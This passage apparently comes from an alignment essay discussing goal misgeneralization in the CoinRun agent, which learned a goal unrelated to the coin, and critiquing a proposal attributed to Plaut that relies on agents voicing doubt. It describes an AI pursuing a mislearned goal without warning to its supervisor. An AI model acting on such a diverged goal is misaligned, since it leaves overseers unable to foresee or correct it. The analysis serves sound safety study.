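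Training therefore has to preserve the agent's uncertainty about its goal, and ordinary training in CoinRun did the opposite. That agent had no motive to hide anything. It ran past the coin because it had learned a goal that didn't involve the coin, and a supervisor waiting for it to express doubt would have had no warning before it reached the wall. Plaut's reply may hold for an agent whose training preserves this uncertainty, but neither the CoinRun studies nor the quitting experiment trained one.
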